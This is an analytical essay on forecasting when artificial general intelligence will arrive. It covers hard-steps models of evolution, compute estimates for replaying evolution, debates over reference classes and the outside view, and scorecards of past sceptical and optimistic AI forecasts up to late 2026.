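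The timing of evolutionary events provides further evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years. Humans therefore appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early, which suggests that it is much longer. In that case most planets never produce intelligence, and it appears on the few others only near the end of the time available.

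Carter suggested that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated the implications with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare successful attempts, the three hardest locks take about the same time, between a fifth and a third of an hour. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about that long in a successful attempt, because any attempt in which it took more than an hour would have failed.

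If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that complete them within the habitable period, the share that finish in the first 80% of it is therefore 0.8^*n*. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the average finishing time as *n*/(*n* + 1) of the period.

| Hard steps | Average finishing time | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
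|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 2 in 10 billion |

Earth's timing is thus compatible with several hard steps but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom find this encouraging for AI, because it means human intelligence did not need a long series of separate strokes of luck. Two hard steps are also unlikely to have happened close together. If there were four hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that another occurred within the last six million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is about 0.4%.

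The timing limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. It also doesn't reveal some kinds of luck. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, but only one design in a million can support human-level intelligence, and whichever design appears first prevents the others from evolving. Intelligent species would then be extremely rare, but their planets' histories would show no unusual delay. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) suggests that competition from a faster route to a dead end can even make a hard step appear to happen sooner.

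The table combines the evidence from timing with the evidence from other animals.

| Part of human evolution | Evidence that it was easy | Does an AI engineer have to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life and complex cells | None from repetition | No |
| First nervous systems | None from repetition | Perhaps, if neurons have important features we have missed |
| From simple nervous systems to clever animals | Good, unless the common ancestor was lucky | Yes, in some form |
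| From clever animals to humans | Weak, though timing allows at most about one hard step | Yes, in some form |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. SSA gives mixed and perhaps moderate support, mainly for the period after nervous systems appeared. That seems a fair reading, but the evidence is weakest for the last row of the table, which matters most for AGI.

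### How large the correction is

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayes' rule to measure how much the selection effect matters. It assumes almost nothing in advance about how long each major transition takes on average, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years. It then compares these possible times with the fossil record, counting only histories in which every transition happened before the Earth became uninhabitable.

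One version of their model has three transitions: the origin of life, complex cells and human intelligence. Adding the fossil dates to this version lowered the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence from 27% to 0.2%. When they left out the correction for selection, the model implied that all the transitions were almost certain to happen within 100 billion years.

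The 0.2% depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil dates rule out transitions that are typically very fast, but they fit an average wait of a hundred billion years about as well as one of a billion billion. As evidence, the failure to build AGI has the same weakness. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had assumed that no transition takes more than about 6 billion years on average, their three-step model would have given even odds that a planet like Earth has more than a 10% chance of producing intelligence. They consider that limit unreasonable. They also accept that SIA would reverse their conclusion.

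Finding that a transition had happened twice would be much more informative than dating it more precisely, because it would rule out extremely long average waits. Multicellular life, for instance, is thought to have evolved more than 40 times.

### The dispute over hard steps since 2025

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, February 2025) argues that there may have been no hard steps. Carter assumed that only hard steps would have delayed intelligence, but for most of its history the Earth had too little oxygen for animals like us. Humans may have appeared late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable, and intelligence may then have followed fairly predictably.

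They also doubt that an innovation found only once must have been improbable. Similar innovations may have appeared in species that died out without leaving a trace. For example, complex cells turned captured bacteria into the structures that carry out photosynthesis more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed this had happened only once. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it had happened twice. The first species with an innovation may also have taken all the available space and prevented others from repeating it.

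Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised version of it. He accepts that the planet took a long time to change, and adds a total delay *Δ* during which the next step could not happen. If the planet is habitable for a time *T*, the average time of the last step becomes

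(*nT* + *Δ*) / (*n* + 1).

With *T* at 5.7 billion years and *Δ* at 1.5 billion, Earth's history fits best with two or three hard steps rather than four. Watson's candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and human intelligence. He suggests testing the model by looking for planets with oxygen produced by life in their atmospheres. Finding one would count strongly against the model.

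The dispute was still open in 2026. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a paper about why we see no aliens, says that criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of Hanson's well-known model, which relies on hard steps.

Only one of Watson's three candidates for hard steps, human intelligence, matters for AI, because engineers do not need to invent photosynthesis or cells. Whether its timing suggests a hard step depends on when evolution could first have produced it. Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, suggests that the change from apes to humans happened too fast to be a hard step. Suppose the step became possible only when apes appeared, about 25 million years ago. If it was hard, it was about equally likely to happen at any time between then and the end of the habitable period, so the chance of its happening in the first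 25 million years was only about 2%. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. If so, the chance of a hard step happening by now was about 31%, and the timing gives little reason to think the step was easy.

### Replaying evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to replay evolution. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers can skip the evolution of cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiplied that by ten to include other animals. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, although the inputs they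 list seem to give 10^34 at the low end.

The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would add about 15 orders of magnitude and only just reach the bottom of the published range. Engineers could make the search far more efficient by selecting for intelligence, whereas much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that the reduction would be large enough for this version of the argument to succeed.

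Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used a similar calculation in an influential 2020 forecast. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, she multiplied about 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 animals and 10^4 operations per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 operations. Her forecast was for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which is not quite the same as AGI, and she gave this estimate only 10% of the weight.

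If evolution succeeded on Earth by luck, 10^41 is too low. To estimate by how much, Erdil used Hanson's model of how far apart alien civilisations are, and put the chance that a planet produces one in about ten billion years at roughly 10^−20. With *N* hard steps, the chance of success grows as the *N*th power of the search time, so engineers could succeed reliably with a single search about 10^(20/*N*) times as long. Repeating separate searches of the original length would take about 10^20 times as much computation.

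Hanson estimated ten hard steps, which gives a correction factor of 100. Four steps give a factor of 100,000, and the two or three that Watson favours give between about 5 million and 10 billion. Fewer hard steps make the correction larger because each step must have been less likely. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10^47. All these corrections are probably too large for AI, because they include any luck involved in producing cells and photosynthesis.

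Other objections change the total even more. A simulated animal needs an environment, and one critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 operations. That much detail is almost certainly unnecessary, since AI systems already learn useful skills in very simple environments.

A commenter on Erdil's post dismissed the approach because it could not have predicted the success of modern neural networks. Erdil replied that the figure was meant as an upper bound, not a best guess. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. This does not contradict the evolutionary bound, because an upper bound can be correct but far too high to help with a forecast.

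Engineers can also study what evolution produced, an advantage that neither the bound nor the correction takes into account. Copying a solution can be much faster than finding it by trial and error. Language models learn from text written by people, so they begin with a great deal of what human intelligence has produced. Even if human intelligence arose through extraordinary luck, engineers may not need the same luck again. We can't learn from evolutionary history how much of that intelligence they can copy from text or from studying brains, because that depends on current methods.

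## The dispute over what AGI should be compared with

Besides comparing AI research with natural selection, people class AGI with the AI predictions that failed in the 1960s, ambitious feats of engineering, technologies that changed the whole economy, and trends in AI that have continued so far. Each comparison leads to a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects every forecast based on past cases, because everything belongs to many classes. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons, for example, belongs to three groups with different death rates.

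### One goal in many classes

Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses two of these comparisons in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. A LessWrong user called taw had classed the idea of explosively self-improving AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which by taw's count had always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had instead compared it with past changes in the speed of growth. By Hanson's figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He expected the next kind of growth to have a doubling time of one or two weeks.

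The three earlier kinds of growth each lasted roughly 7 to 16 doublings. Industrial growth has had perhaps 9 to 12 so far, so if the pattern holds, the next change could come at any time in the next hundred years or so. The table compares this with other reference classes. The two Davidson rows apply his formula to 70 years of failure.

| AGI compared with | Record | Forecast from the end of 2026 |
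|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | All wrong, according to taw | 0% |
| Dated predictions of AI | 15 had come due by 2012, and all failed | 6% chance that the next is right, by Laplace's rule |
| Ambitious engineering goals | Davidson's 1/300 for the first year | 0.3% a year, or 2.6% by the end of 2036 |
| Technologies that transformed society | Davidson's upper limit of 1/130 for the first year | At most 0.5% a year, or 5% by the end of 2036 |
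| Changes in the speed of growth | Three earlier kinds of growth | About 1% a year, or 10% by the end of 2036 |
| The length of software tasks AI can do | Doubling every four months | Month-long tasks in 2027 |

The last row extends a graph by the evaluation group METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human professional. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin says the best models could by then often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. At the current pace, they would be able to complete tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, between about June and October 2027.

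Extending a trend looks more objective than choosing a historical analogy, but it also requires judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He guessed that at 20 times normal speed a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Reaching that point would take

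5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which from August 2026 means about May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought the current speed-up might be as low as 1.04 times, and starting from there the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Neither date is a forecast of AGI, since a company could automate programming long before it could automate everything else.

### When a base rate should decide

Hanson was an early advocate of the outside view among people who write about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), he shared Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between inside and outside views with a futurist mailing list, and three years later he applied it to machine intelligence. He warned that people keep relying on inside views even after learning that outside views work better, partly because an inside view lets them show off what they know. They usually justify this by saying that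 the present case is exceptional. Hanson recommended keeping "a wary open mind" about such excuses.

Yudkowsky objected that this advice discourages people from looking at further evidence. He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. For example, he could compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and predict a much bigger change than Hanson did. He thought people often reach a conclusion by an inside view, find a reference class that supports it, and then claim the authority of the outside view.

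Yudkowsky does think a base rate should sometimes settle the matter. In one example, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays. The past cases are numerous, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and the same forces probably produced them all. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many draws. He adds that the past cases must have been selected in the same way as the new one, a condition that famous unfinished programmes and remembered triumphs do not meet.

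Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to end the conversation. He regards inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on simple features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on longer chains of inference from less familiar concepts. He wanted to know how well earlier thinkers had done with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" before trusting an argument built on them. On this view, a base rate from a few loosely similar cases can still deserve more weight than a long argument from untested ideas.

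In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo complains that people use "outside view" for unrelated methods, including reference classes, extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He found Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast described as both an outside view and an inside view. He guesses that only about 20% of the uses he hears involve a reference class, although the evidence that made the outside view respectable was about reference classes.

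Kokotajlo would let a base rate dominate a forecast when the sample is large and the analogy is close, and he calls anything weaker an analogy. Someone had told him that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had arrived many times before. A reviewer of his post replied that distinguishing inside from outside views had often improved their own forecasts, and that when people use the terms vaguely, others should ask what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but still advised dropping the term "outside view".

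None of the classes in the table meets Yudkowsky's or Kokotajlo's conditions. *The Outside View isn’t magic* suggests replacing a base rate with a model once the model has enough variables and data, but nobody has such a model of AGI either. Hanson's question about which kinds of argument have a good record remains, and there is now some evidence on it for recent AI forecasts.

### How sceptical forecasts have fared

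A forecast that AGI will not arrive by 2032 can't be scored yet, but many of the claims people made to support such forecasts can be.

Surveys of AI researchers were a common source of scepticism. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two of them. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and by 2023 six of their estimates had proved too early and six too late. A repeat of the survey in 2022 did much worse, with nine milestones reached earlier than the new group expected and none later. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

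*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptical 2025 post prompted by the METR graph, argued that the outside view did not support AGI before 2030. It said that people had wrongly predicted AGI since the 1960s, that experts' forecasts were closer to 2050, and that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting an enormous boom. It also said that the graph had few points and that, even if the trend continued, AI would not manage month-long tasks until between late 2028 and early 2031. Its median forecast for human-level AI was somewhere between the mid-2030s and 2040.

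When a reader asked what would change their mind, the author mainly named novel insights from language models, but said it would also count if METR's results held up. Both have happened. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the length of tasks they can complete has grown faster than in METR's original study. The author also thought progress had been slowing for a couple of years, but Wiblin cites an index of about 40 benchmarks on which it had been two to three times faster since September 2024. In 2026 the author added the note "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the post.

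The median of the mid-2030s to 2040 could still be right. But it was a mistake to treat old failures and low interest rates as informative about what AI would do in the next two years. One commenter pointed out at the time that an interest rate is a single number that many other things affect, and the author agreed that it was unreliable.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, went much further and put the chance at less than 0.1%. The October 2025 post defined AGI strictly, as a system that learns from as few examples as a person does and is at least as reliable, adaptable and creative. Bouchard cited the failed predictions about radiologists and driverless cars, and argued that language models mostly memorise, that making them bigger was bringing smaller gains, and that they had little economic use. Bouchard also did not expect rapid improvement in agents, AI systems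 that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and noted that language models had never made a scientific discovery.

The claims about agents and discoveries were out of date within a year. Wiblin reports that by December 2025 tens of thousands of programmers were saying that agents could handle substantial projects. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October and expected them to need another decade, but he changed his mind within two months. The claim about economic use is also out of date, since customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

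Bouchard's point about learning from few examples is still a good one, because AI systems remain much worse at this than people. Bouchard also argued that if language models were not the route to AGI, nobody could develop a replacement within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that language models had gone from an obscure idea in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams in seven years, which would have sounded absurd beforehand. Bouchard replied that they were still not AGI after those seven years, and that even optimists thought they needed at least two more. That reply is fair, but Byrnes's example still makes a probability below 0.1% look overconfident.

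### Optimists by the same standard

The table shows how some other recent forecasts from both sides scored. The figures for sceptical forecasters come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | 2026 |
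| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI does three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI replaces radiologists by 2021 | Has not happened |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Did not happen; 80% of Anthropic's own code by mid-2026 |
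| Sam Altman | Agents join the workforce in 2025 | Scored as a miss; useful coding agents spread that December |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scored these four optimistic predictions as misses and one other as a hit, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One in five is a poor record, but the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than the rest. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

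The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to 75%. Some of the scenario's other predictions were too low. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

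So optimists have mostly been too early, and sceptics have mostly expected too little, sometimes by decades. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most of his examples are also coding and mathematics tests, where AI is strongest. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and some also judged the pace of AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

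These results cover less than two years for most of the forecasts. Optimistic forecasts will look accurate in any period when progress speeds up, just as sceptical ones did during the AI winters.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters still disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster and date | What is forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
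| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a college entrance exam, interprets ambiguous sentences, plays a video game and passes a Turing test | September 2027 |
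| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General" AI that answers expert questions in any subject, passes programming interviews, assembles a Lego set and passes a Turing test | November 2030, range March 2028 to October 2036 |
| LEAP panel, April to May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus that about 1,900 people have answered. In October 2025 the forecast date was October 2033, and it moved about three years closer in one year.

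Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project also shortened its forecast in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of reaching the milestone before 2029 at only 50%.

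LEAP is a panel of experts and superforecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares LEAP's forecast with the State of AI Report's and points out that nobody can score "AGI 2027" fairly without a definition. LEAP's definition is closest to the one used here, though it requires more skill and allows a higher cost. LEAP's members answered before most of the year's mathematical results, and Todd's figures suggest that such panels have been too cautious.

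Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Alexander notes that researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but not to be able to do every occupation until 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion.

### The case for a long wait

Wiblin makes the best current case that AGI could still be far off, although in 2026 he shortened his forecast by about a year, and he thinks companies might fully automate AI research by 2028. His case depends on the difference between clean tasks, where a computer can quickly check the answer, and messy ones, where success is slow to appear and hard to define. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of what models learn from training on clean tasks carries over to messy ones.

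Tests of messy work gave much weaker results. In AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the best model in July 2026 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. In a simulated vending-machine business, models turned $500 into about $10,000, but the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000.

Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. Within two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, and a year or two earlier an AI could not have kept one open. Wiblin could find no measure of whether the gap between clean and messy work was closing.

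There are other reasons to expect a long wait. Current training methods may be unable to produce some ability that AGI needs, such as learning from few examples. Automating AI research might not speed it up much if experiments still have to wait for scarce computers. And by about 2030 the industry may be using such a large share of the world's chips that it can no longer increase its computing power at its current rate.

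These arguments rely on an inside view of how AI systems are trained. Unlike the argument from seventy years of failure, they include a description of results that would refute them. Wiblin would take an AI running a shop or café at a profit as a strong sign that AGI was close.

### How much evidence a low base rate can withstand

Take the 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 that Davidson's calendar model gives. As odds, that is 10 to 369. Bayes' rule says

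new odds = old odds × P(evidence | AGI by 2036) / P(evidence | no AGI by 2036).

To bring the chance up to 50%, the evidence must therefore be about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 3.3 times as likely, would be enough. But if all three reflect the same underlying skill, they count only once, and the chance rises to just 8%.

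High scores on several mathematics tests overlap in this way. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because AI could achieve them by mastering everything a computer can check while staying poor at everything else. Good performance on messy work would be stronger evidence that AGI is near, since it would be harder to explain if AGI were still decades away.

The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who starts at 10%, as the comparison with past changes in growth suggests, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at Bouchard's 0.1% needs a ratio of 999. A ratio of 37 would raise that 0.1% to less than 4%.

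### Why people disagree about whether AGI exists

Under the definition used here, AGI does not exist yet, because it would have to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Current software can't reliably manage a café's orders or complete a month of office work. People who say AGI has already arrived often know about these failures but give them less weight.

Part of the disagreement is about how to combine strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a model is 1.5 times as good as a person at eight kinds of work and 0.3 times as good at two others. Its average is 1.26 times human level, but its two weakest results are far below human level. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as an average will call this model AGI. The standard of "virtually any cognitive task" depends on the weakest results, and an employer who wanted to replace a whole job would apply a similar test.

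People also disagree about whether it matters how a system succeeds. Bouchard holds that a model that needs a million examples where a person needs one is not generally intelligent, whatever it scores on a test. Others care only about the work a system can do. Even a clear definition can exclude systems for reasons that some people find irrelevant. For example, the harder Metaculus question requires a system to assemble a Lego set, so software that could do every office job in the world might not count.
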